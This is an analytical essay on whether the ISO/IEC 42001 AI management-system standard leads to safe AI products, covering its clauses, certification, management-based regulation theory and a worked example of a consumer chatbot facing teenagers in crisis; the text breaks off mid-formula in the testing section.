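# Can management-system standards make AI products safe? The arguments and the evidence

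## What management-system standards require and what they leave to the company

A management-system standard sets out how an organisation must write policy, assign responsibility, assess risk, check its own work and improve. It does not specify what the organisation's products must achieve, unlike a product-safety standard, which sets requirements, tests or limits that the product itself must meet. An international management-system standard for artificial intelligence, ISO/IEC 42001, has existed since December 2023, and a company can hire an outside auditor to certify that it conforms.

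People disagree about how much applying ISO/IEC 42001 improves safety. Some argue that an organisation that applies it rigorously will arrive at the concrete safety measures experienced researchers would recommend, even though the standard names no test an AI product must pass. Others argue that the company decides for itself how safe its products must be, so a conforming organisation can release products made carefully or carelessly. Both views depend on what the standard requires a company to do.

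### Quality systems and helmet tests

The most familiar management-system standard is ISO 9001, the quality standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). More than a million organisations in 189 countries use it, according to *ISO 9001:2026*, a guide from the American National Standards Institute. To get an ISO 9001 certificate, a manufacturer of bicycle helmets has to find out what its customers and the law require of a helmet, control its suppliers and production, check helmets before releasing them, deal with defective ones and audit itself. ISO 9001 does not specify how hard a blow a helmet must absorb, so the manufacturer also needs a product-safety standard, which in Europe is EN 1078. To test a helmet against EN 1078, a laboratory straps it to a dummy head, drops both onto an anvil at a set speed, and fails the helmet if the head's peak acceleration exceeds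 250 times that of gravity.

The manufacturer needs both documents. ISO's *Quality management systems — Requirements* (2026), the final draft of the current edition, calls its requirements "complementary to requirements for products and services". The factory takes the limit of 250 from outside, and its quality system keeps production within it. An AI company often has no equivalent of the drop test. Unless a contract or a law such as the EU AI Act sets a limit, the company has to write its own, as well as the system for keeping to it.

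### What ISO/IEC 42001 contains

ISO wrote the AI standard jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The Bureau of Indian Standards' edition, *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), has the same wording as the original. The European Committee for Standardization approved the European edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) without changes in March 2026. The standard applies to any organisation, including a sole trader, that provides or uses products or services containing AI.

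The standard's obligations are in clauses 4 to 10, which follow the Plan-Do-Check-Act loop. The organisation sets objectives and finds the means to reach them, carries out the plan, measures the results, and corrects what fell short. Other ISO management-system standards use the same clause numbers and titles, so a company with an ISO 9001 system can extend it to cover AI.

Clauses 4 and 5 require the organisation to determine its role (developer, provider, user), identify who has a stake in its AI systems and set the boundaries of the management system. Top management must then issue an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Clause 6 covers planning, including the work on risk. Clause 7 requires the organisation to provide resources, ensure that its staff are competent, keep evidence of their competence and control its documents. Under clause 8, it carries out the plan, with new risk and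 impact assessments at planned intervals and around significant changes. Clause 9 requires monitoring, internal audits and a periodic review by top management. Clause 10 requires the organisation to correct anything that fails to conform, look for the cause and check that the correction worked.

The risk assessment follows a fixed order. The organisation first writes risk criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. It then identifies risks, estimates their consequences and (where applicable) their realistic likelihood, assigns each a level, compares the levels with the criteria and ranks the risks for treatment. It must consider consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself. Next it chooses how to treat the risks and determines which controls (measures that maintain or modify a risk) it needs. Designated managers approve the treatment plan and accept the residual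 risk, which is the risk that remains after the controls are in place.

Clause 6.1.2 requires the organisation to identify risks "that aid or prevent achieving its AI objectives", and the organisation sets those objectives. Annex C lists eleven possible objectives, including safety, fairness, privacy and maintainability, and the organisation picks the relevant ones. A company that never made safety an objective could therefore run an orderly risk process that mostly addressed other concerns.

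The AI system impact assessment partly closes that gap. Whatever its objectives, the organisation must determine how the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. It must document the result and consider it in the risk assessment, but no clause prohibits release if the findings are severe.

Annex A lists 38 reference controls in nine groups: policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the system life cycle, data, information for interested parties, use, and relations with suppliers and customers. Most of them require the organisation to define, document or assess something, and none contains a numerical limit. The control on testing, for instance, requires the organisation to define and document "verification and validation measures" and to specify criteria for using them. Perhaps the closest thing to a product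 requirement is the control on event logs, which the organisation must keep at least while the system is in use.

Annex B, the implementation guidance, is more concrete. It covers release criteria, acceptable error rates, protection from reprisals for staff who report concerns, and consulting researchers and other experts where an organisation needs them to understand a system's impacts. But the guidance uses "should" where the clauses use "shall". An organisation must consider the guidance but may replace it with its own implementation without justifying the change.

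The organisation does not have to adopt all 38 controls in Annex A. It checks the controls it has chosen against the annex to make sure it has omitted nothing necessary, and adds others if it needs them. It then produces a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for each inclusion and exclusion. One permitted reason for excluding a control is that the organisation's own risk assessment found it unnecessary. The statement therefore depends on the risk criteria the organisation set for itself. If those criteria accept more risk, fewer risks need treatment and the organisation can justify leaving out more controls.

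### The decisions that stay with the organisation

The table sets out the main points at which the text fixes a procedure and the organisation supplies the content.

| Decision | What the text requires | What the organisation settles |
|---|---|---|
| Scope (4.3) | Documented boundaries, set after considering context and interested parties | Which products, teams and sites fall inside |
| Risk criteria (6.1.1) | Criteria that help separate acceptable from unacceptable risks | Where the line lies |
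| Controls (6.1.3) | A comparison with Annex A, with reasons for inclusion and exclusion | Which controls are necessary |
| Tests (A.6.2.4) | Documented measures, with criteria for their use | Which tests, on what data, with what pass mark |
| Release (A.6.2.5) | A deployment plan, and "appropriate requirements" met beforehand | What counts as appropriate |
| Residual risk (6.1.3) | Acceptance by designated management | Who accepts it, and how much |
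| Monitoring (9.1) | Methods that give valid results, where applicable | What to measure, and when |

A company can apply the standard to only part of its business. Under the standard's definitions, "organization" can mean just the part of a larger entity that the management system covers, and "top management" then means the people who run that part. A company could include a customer-service product and leave out its research laboratory, in which case its certificate would be genuine but would provide no information about the laboratory.

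For the choice of tests, the guidance in Annex B has an example of its own. An organisation can decide that the F1 score is the right measure of performance, and then set the value it expects the system to reach. The F1 score combines precision P, the share of the system's alarms that are correct, with recall R, the share of real cases it catches:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A hypothetical tool that looks for skin cancer in photographs has an F1 score of about 0.74 if its precision is 0.95 and its recall is 0.60. The score is the same if the two figures are swapped. The first version misses 40 per cent of the cancers and the second misses 5 per cent, but an organisation that chose F1 and a pass mark of 0.70 would pass both. A competent team would probably notice this and test recall separately. The guidance supports doing so, since it ties the choice of measure to the impact of false alarms and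 missed cases and mentions the recommendations of domain experts as one basis for acceptable values, but it does not set those values itself.

If a system cannot meet the documented criteria, Annex B advises the organisation to reconsider or manage the deficiencies of the system's intended use, its performance requirements and the organisation's way of addressing the impacts. Sometimes this is sensible engineering, because a tool that fails as a diagnostic aid may work well enough for sorting images. But the advice also allows a company to lower the pass mark.

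This freedom has limits. A company must design its risk assessment so that repeated assessments can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results". Under clause 8.3, it must verify that its risk treatment works and return to the treatment process if it does not. It must also choose internal auditors and run audits so that the process is objective and impartial. A company can set lenient criteria under these rules, but it must write them down, apply them consistently, and have a manager approve the risk it accepts. An auditor can examine these records, but the public may see much less, because the company makes its list of controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate".

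Practitioners who have worked through the standard read it similarly. Davies (2024), in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, a guide for privacy professionals, calls it "light on detail" and thinks it will suit organisations that already have a framework better than those looking for a complete template. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for makers of medical devices, considers the requirements sensible but often too generic to implement directly, and cites the control on testing as an example. It also ranks its own AI guideline above ISO/IEC 42001 and offers manufacturers consulting and training, which is a reason for some caution about its priorities, but anyone can check its reading of the testing control against the text.

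### ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894

The introduction to ISO/IEC 42001 states that the standard "avoids specific guidance on management processes" and says organisations can combine accepted frameworks, other international standards and their own experience. For risk management, the main candidates are ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894. ISO 31000:2018 is a general guide for any organisation and any kind of risk. It describes a cycle in which the organisation sets the context and criteria, identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats risks, and keeps the results under review. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts that approach to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 refers organisations to it for help in deciding how much risk they are willing to take, more detail on sources of AI risk, and ways to analyse impacts.

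Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, places the three standards in one managerial tradition, in which ISO 31000 supplies the vocabulary, ISO/IEC 23894 adapts it to AI, and ISO/IEC 42001 adds a cycle of policy, responsibility and review. A company that uses all three will have a better-described method for finding and weighing risks than one that uses ISO/IEC 42001 alone, but it will still have to decide for itself what level of risk is too high. Dhiman makes the same point about ISO/IEC 42001, which he says governs an organisation's processes and leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contract or law.

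### How certification works

An organisation can audit itself, or a customer or an independent body can audit it. Only an independent audit can lead to certification, a written statement by the outside auditing body that the organisation conforms to the standard. ISO's *What's the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?* adds that certification is possible only for standards that contain requirements and not only guidance. Organisations can therefore be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, but not to ISO 31000 or ISO/IEC 23894, which only give guidance. A certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

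National accreditation bodies, such as DAkkS in Germany and ANAB in the United States, check certification bodies against another standard, ISO/IEC 17021. Since 1 January 2026, Global ACI has managed the arrangements by which the national bodies recognise one another's work, as ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation* explains. The timetable for the new edition of ISO 9001 illustrates how these levels connect. Global ACI (2026) gave accreditation bodies until 31 March 2027 to prepare and certification bodies until 30 June 2027 to submit their declarations. From 31 March 2028, it allows new accredited certificates only to the new edition.

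Accreditation is voluntary for certifiers, so a buyer has to check whether a certifier has it. Davies and the Johner Institute advise companies to choose an accredited body, and the institute considers certificates from unaccredited bodies to be of little value. Even with accreditation, nobody in this chain has to test the AI product. The auditor examines whether the organisation has the required processes, follows them and keeps the records.

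### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that ISO/IEC 42001 leads to safe products can mean quite different things, and evidence that settles one version may leave another untouched.

The weak form of the claim is that the standard permits the measures experts recommend. The text alone is enough to show that this is true. No clause forbids a recommended measure, and an organisation may add any control it considers necessary.

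The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has paired the outcomes in its voluntary AI framework with clauses of the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. One outcome is that a system is demonstrably safe, keeps its residual risk within the organisation's tolerance and can fail safely. NIST pairs it with the clause on carrying out risk assessments and the guidance on testing, monitoring and event logs, so a company could pursue this outcome through its management system. The pairing does not oblige it to do so. Another outcome is that independent assessors, or internal experts who did not build the system, take part in regular assessments. NIST pairs this with, among others, the clauses on risk assessment and the internal audit programme, but neither clause requires such people to assess the AI system itself. Dhiman warns that mappings of this kind are incomplete and in places misleading.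 Because the clauses permit poor measures as well as excellent ones, the weak form, though true, does little for anyone who wants to rely on a certificate.

The middle form holds that competent people who follow the standard in earnest will reach the recommended measures. "In earnest" can usefully be defined as having competent staff, adequate resources, real testing and the power to stop a release. Clauses 7.1 and 7.2 cover resources and competence. The guidance on approvals and sign-offs before deployment at most implies the power to stop a release. The definition must not include reaching the right measures, because the middle form would then be true by definition and no failure could count against it.

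A direct test would be an experiment in which experts list the measures they would want for a given product and seal the list. Several competent teams would then apply ISO/IEC 42001 to the product without seeing the list, while equally skilled teams worked without the standard. If the teams using the standard matched the list and the others fell short, that would be strong support for the standard. If both groups matched it equally well, the teams' competence would explain the result and the standard would have added little. It also matters which measures a team misses, because a team that identifies nine out of ten may have missed the one that prevents the worst harm. Indirect evidence can come from worked applications of the standard, comparisons with what frontier AI developers do, and other industries, provided researchers can separate the effect of adopting a standard from the tendency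 of safer firms to seek certificates.

The strong form of the claim is that an auditor could fail an organisation that did not reach the measures. Customers and regulators need this version because they cannot see from outside whether a company was serious. The text gives an auditor clear grounds to fail an organisation that has no risk criteria, skipped the impact assessment, failed to carry out its own treatment plan or accepted residual risk without approval.

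An auditor has a harder case to make against an organisation that has written down a low bar, approved it and kept to it. The auditor would have to rely on the standard's general words, arguing for instance that the risk assessment could not produce "valid" results, that the staff lacked competence, or that the organisation had failed to determine all the "necessary" controls. The last argument is probably the strongest, but the clause defines necessity by reference to the treatment options the organisation chose. The auditor might also argue that a test every serious developer runs has become a requirement, because the standard's definition of a requirement includes expectations implied by custom or common practice. It is uncertain whether a certification body would accept that argument, and the Johner Institute notes that there is still little experience of what certifiers examine and how.

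The most direct evidence on the strong form would come from audit records of refusals, suspensions or formal findings in which an auditor named a missing safety measure and cited the clause it breached. Researchers could also run a trial in which they give several auditors the same file, from an organisation with complete paperwork and a plainly inadequate test, and record how many refuse the certificate and whether they give the same reason.

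## Theoretical arguments: how a general standard could lead to specific safety measures

Scholars were debating management-based regulation long before anyone wrote a standard for AI. Laws of this kind require firms to plan for and manage their own risks, but don't prescribe measures or results. ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, but it requires much the same planning. The main argument that a standard with no product tests could still lead to safe products therefore comes from the theory behind these laws.

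### Planning, action and results

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) explain that a regulator can intervene when a firm plans, when it acts, or when it produces results. For a meat plant, a rule on action might require a certain kind of refrigerator, and a rule on results might limit the Salmonella in the finished meat. A rule on planning would require the plant to work out where contamination could get in and how to prevent it.

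Rules that require specific actions suit industries in which firms work alike and technology changes slowly, because the regulator can study the problem once and prescribe one solution. Rules that require specific results suit harms that the regulator can measure cheaply. Neither type works well when firms differ widely and the harm is hard to measure, and Coglianese and Lazer think the case for requiring firms to plan is strongest under those conditions.

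Food is one of their main examples. American meat inspectors traditionally looked at and smelled carcasses, which does not reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but perishable meat sometimes has to ship before the results come back. A single fixed procedure would not work either, since even two makers of the same fruit juice use different ingredients, techniques and buildings. Chemical accidents raise similar problems. They are rare, no simple test shows whether a plant handles its chemicals safely, and the federal workplace rule on preventing them covers more than 25,000 sites.

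In industries like these, the people who run a plant usually know more than any inspector about how it could go wrong. But Coglianese and Lazer expect firms to underinvest in safety when other people bear part of the harm, so they think planning rules will usually need government enforcement.

This is partly an argument by elimination. It gives a reason to prefer planning rules where the alternatives are impractical, but it does not establish how many unsafe products would still reach the market.

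### How well AI fits the theory

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that AI has both features that favour planning rules. AI products range from film recommendations to cancer screening, differ in design and training data, and change as developers update them. A fixed rule on how to build them can easily fail to achieve its aim. For example, if a regulator banned developers from using race as a variable, a model could still learn to use postcodes to discriminate by race.

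Results are hard to measure too. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that many performance metrics mislead because they measure what a system produces but not how it does so. In an earlier essay in The Regulatory Review, *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, Coglianese doubts that regulators could write clear, checkable performance tests for most algorithms, and asks how safe is safe enough. Some companies also like the flexible approach. Alexandru Voica of the AI video company Synthesia told CEPA, a policy institute, that rigid laws have trouble keeping up with the technology and that standards had given his company structure. But companies have an interest in flexible rules, so their approval is weak evidence about safety.

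The fit is much worse for narrow products. Coglianese and Crum concede that an AI-assisted braking system could reasonably face the same test as any other braking system. They also accept some fixed rules for general-purpose systems, such as requiring a chatbot to give crisis hotline details when a user asks how to harm themselves. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) similarly proposes that general AI standards supply methods, while sector standards add the metrics and thresholds for products such as tools that support clinical decisions.

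So the theory gives little reason to let the maker of a braking system set its own threshold for passing a safety test. It supports a standard like ISO/IEC 42001 much more strongly for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list all the model's uses in advance.

Scholars who favour flexibility, even for general-purpose models, want outsiders to watch how companies use it. Coglianese and Crum call for audits by regulators or third parties because firms may otherwise produce plans only as a formality. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, and adding specific rules over time, partly because safety practices are new and developers are best placed to improve them. But the paper also assumes that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, and it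 calls for regulators and third parties to oversee closely how companies apply the principles. A company that merely adopts ISO/IEC 42001 gets the flexibility but not necessarily the oversight.

### From a general duty to a specific measure

The food industry has a well-developed version of the process, called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). A firm draws a flow chart of its production and looks for hazards at each stage. It finds the points where it can control them, sets a limit for each point, and decides how and how often to check. If a check shows that a limit was not met, the firm must find and remove the cause, bring the process back under control and keep the affected food off the market. US regulators publish guides with examples, but the firm chooses the limits and methods. The process can turn a general duty to prevent contamination into specific measures, such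 as a minimum cooking temperature and hourly readings.

The same steps can produce specific measures for AI. For example, a competent team could apply ISO/IEC 42001 to the hypothetical skin-cancer tool from the previous section.

The team begins by identifying hazards. The most serious is a missed melanoma, so the team asks which patients the tool is most likely to fail and finds that few of its training photographs show dark skin. A real team might not look hard enough to discover this. When the US Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations of the HACCP rules at 44, and at 42 of those the hazard analysis was incomplete. The 47 plants were less than 1 per cent of those it inspected, so the share may not hold for the whole industry. Coglianese and Lazer also see a deeper problem, that the hazards only a firm's own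 experts would notice are often the easiest for it to keep to itself. An outside reviewer with the right expertise can reduce this problem but probably not remove it.

Next the team evaluates the risk. A missed melanoma can kill, and the risk to patients with dark skin is too high under the team's criteria, though it could have been acceptable under others.

To treat the risk, the team might collect more photographs, block results for images unlike those the tool was trained on, or send uncertain cases to a dermatologist. An experienced researcher might recommend the same concrete measures, though no clause of ISO/IEC 42001 mentions them. The team may still reject a measure because it costs too much.

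Verification then means measuring how many cancers the tool catches for each skin tone, using photographs from clinics that supplied no training data. Tests can leave out important conditions. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona at night. Its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not settle on a classification. Coglianese and Crum suggest that a regulator or auditor reviewing the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. Although this suggestion benefits from hindsight, darkness is an obvious hazard for a car, and a reviewer who asked which conditions the tests had left out would have had a fair chance of raising it.

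Correction can repair mistakes made earlier. If clinics report missed cancers, the team can look for the cause, retrain the tool and repeat the tests. This works only if the failures come to light, and a patient who receives a false all-clear may not learn for years that the tool was wrong. Correction also offers little protection against a disaster so severe that even one would be unacceptable to the company.

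A general duty can therefore lead to specific measures if the team looks in the right places and its criteria lead it to act on what it finds.

### When the company sets its own criteria

The figures in this illustration are invented. A control would cost a company 2 million and prevent 10 million of expected harm. The company would bear a tenth of that harm itself, through refunds and lost customers, and the public would bear the rest. If C is the cost of the control, H the harm it prevents and s the company's share of the harm, the control pays for the company only when

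s × H > C

Here s × H is 1 million and C is 2 million, so the company loses 1 million by adopting the control. Society as a whole would gain 8 million.

The company could decline the control and still follow the process. ISO/IEC 42001 requires it to consider consequences for individuals and societies, so it records that 9 million of harm would fall on other people. But the company wrote its own risk criteria, which make a risk acceptable if reducing it would cost the company more than the company would save. A designated manager then signs to accept the residual risk. An auditor might be shocked by this decision but struggle to identify a clause that it breaches.

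Defenders of the standard can fairly reply that no company has to write such criteria. Managers may care about the people their product could hurt, or worry about a scandal, and a company that counted all 10 million would adopt the control. A company can follow the process in either case, but it will make the decision the public would want only if it chooses to count the public's losses.

Coglianese and Lazer model when a planning requirement is enough on its own. A firm will plan voluntarily if it expects to gain more from the resulting measures than the planning costs. Once it has a plan, it will carry out the profitable measures. A planning requirement therefore helps most when a measure would benefit the firm but the firm would never have looked for it. A Massachusetts law of this kind makes firms plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but does not make them carry out the plans. In one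 survey, about 80 per cent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they identified. More planning would not help with the control in the illustration, because the company already knows about it and would lose money by adopting it.

Making firms carry out their plans can discourage them from planning, as an example from Coglianese and Lazer shows. A firm sees a 10 per cent chance that planning will reveal a way to gain $1 million, which is worth $100,000 on average. If planning costs less than that, the firm plans. But if there is also a 10 per cent chance that planning will reveal something that helps only the public, and the regulator will then force the firm to spend $2 million on it, the average value of planning falls to minus $100,000 and the firm would rather not plan. ISO/IEC 42001 may create a mild form of this incentive, since a company has to implement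 the treatment plan it approves and so has a reason to keep the plan short.

Liability can change the company's decision without changing the standard. If courts made the company pay for more than a ninth of the 9 million that now falls on others, its own losses would exceed 2 million and the control would pay for itself, so even patchy enforcement might be enough. But victims have to show who harmed them, and Coglianese and Lazer note that contaminated food is hard to trace to a particular plant. Liability also weakens when the possible damage exceeds what a company owns. Suppose the 10 million is the expected loss from a one-in-a-thousand chance of a 10 billion disaster, and the company is worth 500 million. It cannot lose more than 500 million, so the control saves it at most half a million on average, and it would decline to pay 2 million even if the courts never made a mistake.

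The other remedy is for someone outside the company to set the criteria. The US Federal Aviation Administration limits the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing its flight and landing safely to one in a billion per flight hour. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these limits with those of frontier AI companies, which mostly set thresholds for what a model can do rather than for how likely it is to hurt people.

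In the illustration, a regulator could require any control that costs less than the total harm it prevents. The company would then have to adopt the control, which costs 2 million and prevents 10 million in harm, regardless of how much of that harm the company itself would bear. Like the helmet factory's, its management system would be used to keep production within a limit that somebody else has set. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that the acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI has to come from a public decision, not self-certification, and that no major jurisdiction has yet made that decision.

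Applying an outside rule of this sort still requires an estimate of the harm. If the company makes the estimate and arrives at 1.5 million instead of 10 million, it can decline the control again. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions under great uncertainty, partly because it deals badly with harms that are hard to quantify. Someone outside the company would therefore have to check the estimate as well as set the rule.

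### When nobody knows the right measure

A management process can organise what people know and help them decide where to look, but it cannot supply a test that nobody has invented. *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* makes this point by comparing AI with nuclear power. Engineers understand how a nuclear plant works and how it can fail, but the essay argues that uncertainty about advanced AI models is far greater. Ruling out a risk with confidence requires a deep understanding of the system. Specialists still disagree about much of the risk from frontier AI, so a team that follows every clause of a standard may still find no settled answer about that risk.

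*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) makes the related argument that the EU AI Act's detailed processes improve safety only to the extent that the regulator correctly predicted which ones would prevent harm. ISO/IEC 42001 partly avoids this problem by letting a company add whatever it finds necessary, but the company must then predict what will prevent harm.

Gaps in the field's knowledge do not refute the claim that a rigorous process leads to the measures experienced researchers would recommend, because those researchers cannot recommend a test that does not exist either. The gaps do weaken the further claim that taking those measures makes a product safe.

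Researchers who do not know whether a product is harmful can also recommend a limited release, closer monitoring, more research or a delay. Coglianese and Crum think management rules are especially useful for poorly defined harms, because the rules make firms define those harms and keep looking for them. But I expect a process to produce such caution only if the company's criteria are suitable. ISO/IEC 42001 allows a company to treat a serious unknown as unacceptable and hold back, but it also allows a company to treat the lack of evidence of harm as evidence of low risk and release the product.

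### What counts as rigorous

Suppose a certified company releases a product that experts consider badly tested. A defender of ISO/IEC 42001 could reply that the company had not applied the standard rigorously. If the only evidence for this is the bad testing, the defence is circular, and the same defence could be made after any failure.

The same argument can be made about the figures on meat plants. Someone could take the 42 incomplete hazard analyses as a sign that planning rules lead to poor planning, or blame the plants for not following a good rule. A customer deciding whether to trust a plant because it is subject to HACCP should count these failures against the system, since the customer cannot tell which plants took it seriously, but a plant manager deciding whether HACCP is worth doing well can reasonably disregard them.

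An assessor can avoid this circular reasoning only by judging rigour before seeing which measures the company chose. The assessor could check the company's staff, resources and testing, and whether anyone has the power to stop a release. Coglianese and Lazer similarly suggest that regulators could look at whether a firm hired trained people and studied the causes of its hazards. But they expect such checks to be enough only where the firm gains by acting on what it finds. The company in the illustration could have excellent staff, a generous budget and real tests, and still decline the control.

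Rigour in this sense would therefore lead to the recommended measures only if the company's criteria also gave full weight to harm suffered by other people. Adding this condition would not be circular, because a company can commit to it before anyone knows which controls the condition will support. But it would go beyond what ISO/IEC 42001 requires.

Even then, assessors need expertise to tell a real test from a token one. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant it oversaw, but according to Coglianese and Lazer, they could check whether a plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was good. Better-qualified assessors could do both, but they would rely on their own view of what a good plan contains, so the definition of rigour would again depend on expert recommendations. Asking them to score the process without seeing the measures chosen would limit this problem.

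### What the standard adds to expertise

Competent people who arrive at good measures while following ISO/IEC 42001 might have arrived at them anyway. The first poster in the forum discussion *How valuable are formalized frameworks for safety, risk assessment, etc* raises this doubt, asking whether formal frameworks prevent failures or mostly restate common sense in a form that institutions can recognise.

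One participant defended the frameworks for the distinctions they draw, arguing that people working on AI safety had used "risk thresholds" to mean both how much risk someone is willing to accept and a measurement that indicates how much risk there is. For the skin-cancer tool, the first might be the number of missed cancers that doctors and patients would tolerate, and the second a score on a set of test photographs. A team that confuses the two may think a good score shows that the risk is acceptable. Preventing this confusion seems a real benefit, but when another participant asked for a case from a different industry in which a framework had prevented it, the defender could not name one.

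A better argument is that a standard could lead firms to fund safety work they would otherwise skip. Coglianese and Lazer observe that firms often do not look for improvements because the expected gain does not cover the cost of the search, and that a planning requirement forces them to look. Inside an AI company, the safety researchers may already know which test they want but lack the budget for it. A researcher can cite the standard's requirement to provide resources when pressing for the test, and a manager who refuses has to be named as responsible for the decision. This leverage may be more useful to the researcher than anything they could learn about AI from the standard.

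Planning can also help experts who each see only part of a product. Coglianese and Lazer think planning is particularly important where harm comes from breakdowns in complex systems, or where many people and machines have to work together. The engineer who trained the skin-cancer tool may know that it fails on blurred photographs, while the sales team knows that clinics use old cameras. A required risk assessment gives them an occasion to put the two facts together.

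The standard cannot do much for a company that lacks the relevant experts. The essay *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard* distinguishes organisations that seem trustworthy in general from those with the specific skills needed to develop very advanced AI safely. A well-run, honest company could be certified and still lack those skills. ISO/IEC 42001 requires competent staff, but the company decides what competence the work needs, and it is unlikely to hire a specialist in a hazard it does not know about.

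If this is right, the standard should make the most difference at companies whose experts know what to do but lack the power to do it. It should make little difference at companies whose experts already have that power, or that have no such experts. Any benefit may also fade. The Regulatory Review essay warns that firms can take such duties seriously at first but later treat them as routine paperwork.

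## A worked application: ISO/IEC 42001 applied to a consumer chatbot

Suppose a company is about to release a general chatbot for homework, recipes, computer code and conversation, and anyone aged 13 or over can open an account. One real hazard is an unsafe reply to a teenager in a mental-health crisis, late in a long conversation. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that nearly one in five American teenagers and young adults use AI for mental-health advice.

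Two hypothetical teams apply ISO/IEC 42001 to this chatbot. The minimal team does the least that would satisfy an auditor. The rigorous team has competent staff, enough money and the power to stop the release, and it runs real tests. It has also promised to count harm to users in full, which the standard does not require. Where the two teams' results differ, an auditor can object to the minimal team's work only if the standard's wording rules it out.

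### Who could be hurt, and how

Both teams start by listing the people with a stake in the chatbot. The minimal team lists customers, staff, regulators and "users", and notes that users want a helpful service that obeys the law. The rigorous team lists 13-year-olds and adults separately. It also adds parents and the crisis lines that will have to answer the calls if the chatbot refers thousands of teenagers to them.

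The Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of ISO/IEC 42001 defines an interested party as anyone a decision can affect, so an auditor could object if the company's list of interested parties left out teenagers altogether. But clause 4.2 lets the company decide which parties are relevant and which of their requirements it will address, so a list with a single row for "users" would probably pass.

In its impact assessment, the minimal team writes that the chatbot "may produce inappropriate content on sensitive topics" and proposes a content filter. The rigorous team asks psychologists how a crisis tends to unfold and writes a scenario. In it, a 15-year-old asks for help with an essay, mentions not sleeping, and an hour later hints that the family would be better off without them. When the chatbot asks what they mean, the teenager changes the subject and the chatbot goes back to the essay.

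Some of the standard's wording supports the rigorous team's approach. Annex B advises organisations to consider effects on "physical or psychological well-being" and the "specific protection needs of groups such as children", and to consult experts where necessary. But Annex B is only guidance, so an auditor could not require an organisation to involve psychologists.

The binding clause, 6.1.4, covers the consequences of the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse. A teenager looking for comfort does not fit easily under either kind of use, because the company did not design the chatbot for this purpose but the teenager is hardly misusing it. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) describes this mismatch between what general chatbots are for and what people do with them. "Deployment" is broad enough to cover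 the case, and an auditor could rely on it if the minimal team had left out mental health entirely. It would help the auditor little if the team had mentioned the subject in one vague line.

### How much failure to accept

The minimal team scores risks on a grid of severity and likelihood. It rates a harmful reply in a crisis as "severe" but "rare". The grid combines these into "medium", which the company's criteria accept. An auditor could ask how the team arrived at "rare", because clause 6.1.2 requires a "realistic likelihood" where applicable. But if the team produced some figures, the auditor could not object to the criteria themselves.

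The rigorous team works out how many people the rate represents. Suppose a trial suggests that 2,000 teenagers a week will talk to the chatbot about suicide. If 5 per cent of those conversations contain a dangerous reply, that is 100 teenagers a week, which the team decides is far too many. It sets separate limits for replies that encourage self-harm and replies that miss a warning sign, so that a good score on one can't offset a bad score on the other.

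The team also has to decide what counts as a pass, which can matter more than the percentage it chooses. Mock and colleagues rated replies as pass, partial or fail. One criterion, on emotional dependence, was whether a chatbot discouraged a teenager from relying on it in place of other people. When developers' instructions told the chatbots that the user was a teenager, they failed this criterion 15 per cent of the time and partly met it 67 per cent, leaving about 18 per cent full passes. A company could report a success rate of 85 per cent for these chatbots if it counted partial answers as passes, but only about 18 per cent if it did not.

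No words in ISO/IEC 42001 separate the two teams at this point. Clause 6.1.1 requires risk criteria, and both teams have them.

### Choosing the controls

The minimal team installs a filter that checks each message for words such as "suicide" and displays a hotline number when it finds one. It also adds a line to the terms of use saying that the chatbot is not a therapist.

The rigorous team keeps the filter but knows from its impact assessment that the teenager may never use the word, so it adds a detector that analyzes the whole conversation. It instructs the chatbot to ask directly about suicide when the signs accumulate, to return to the question if the teenager avoids it, and to help them think of an adult they trust. It also arranges a link to a crisis service and checks that somebody answers.

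Clause 6.1.3 requires the company to determine all the controls necessary for the treatment it has chosen. If that treatment is "display a hotline number when a user mentions suicide", the filter is the only control necessary. Comparing the company's controls with Annex A would not expose the gap, because none of the annex's 38 controls mentions a user in crisis. Both teams could tick all 38, so their statements of applicability might look almost the same.

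*AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a primer that compares several companies' practices, reports that all of them have at least a word filter of this kind, which reacts to phrases in a single message. It also reports that OpenAI found its safeguards degrade over long conversations. A company with only the minimal team's filter would therefore have a control that its competitors also have, and one known to be weak against this hazard.

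### Testing before release

The minimal team sends the chatbot 50 single messages about suicide, sees a safe reply to each and records a pass. There are two things wrong with this test, and the same formula explains both. If a chatbot has a probability p of failing on each try, and the tries are independent, the probability of no failure in n tries is

(1 − p)ⁿ

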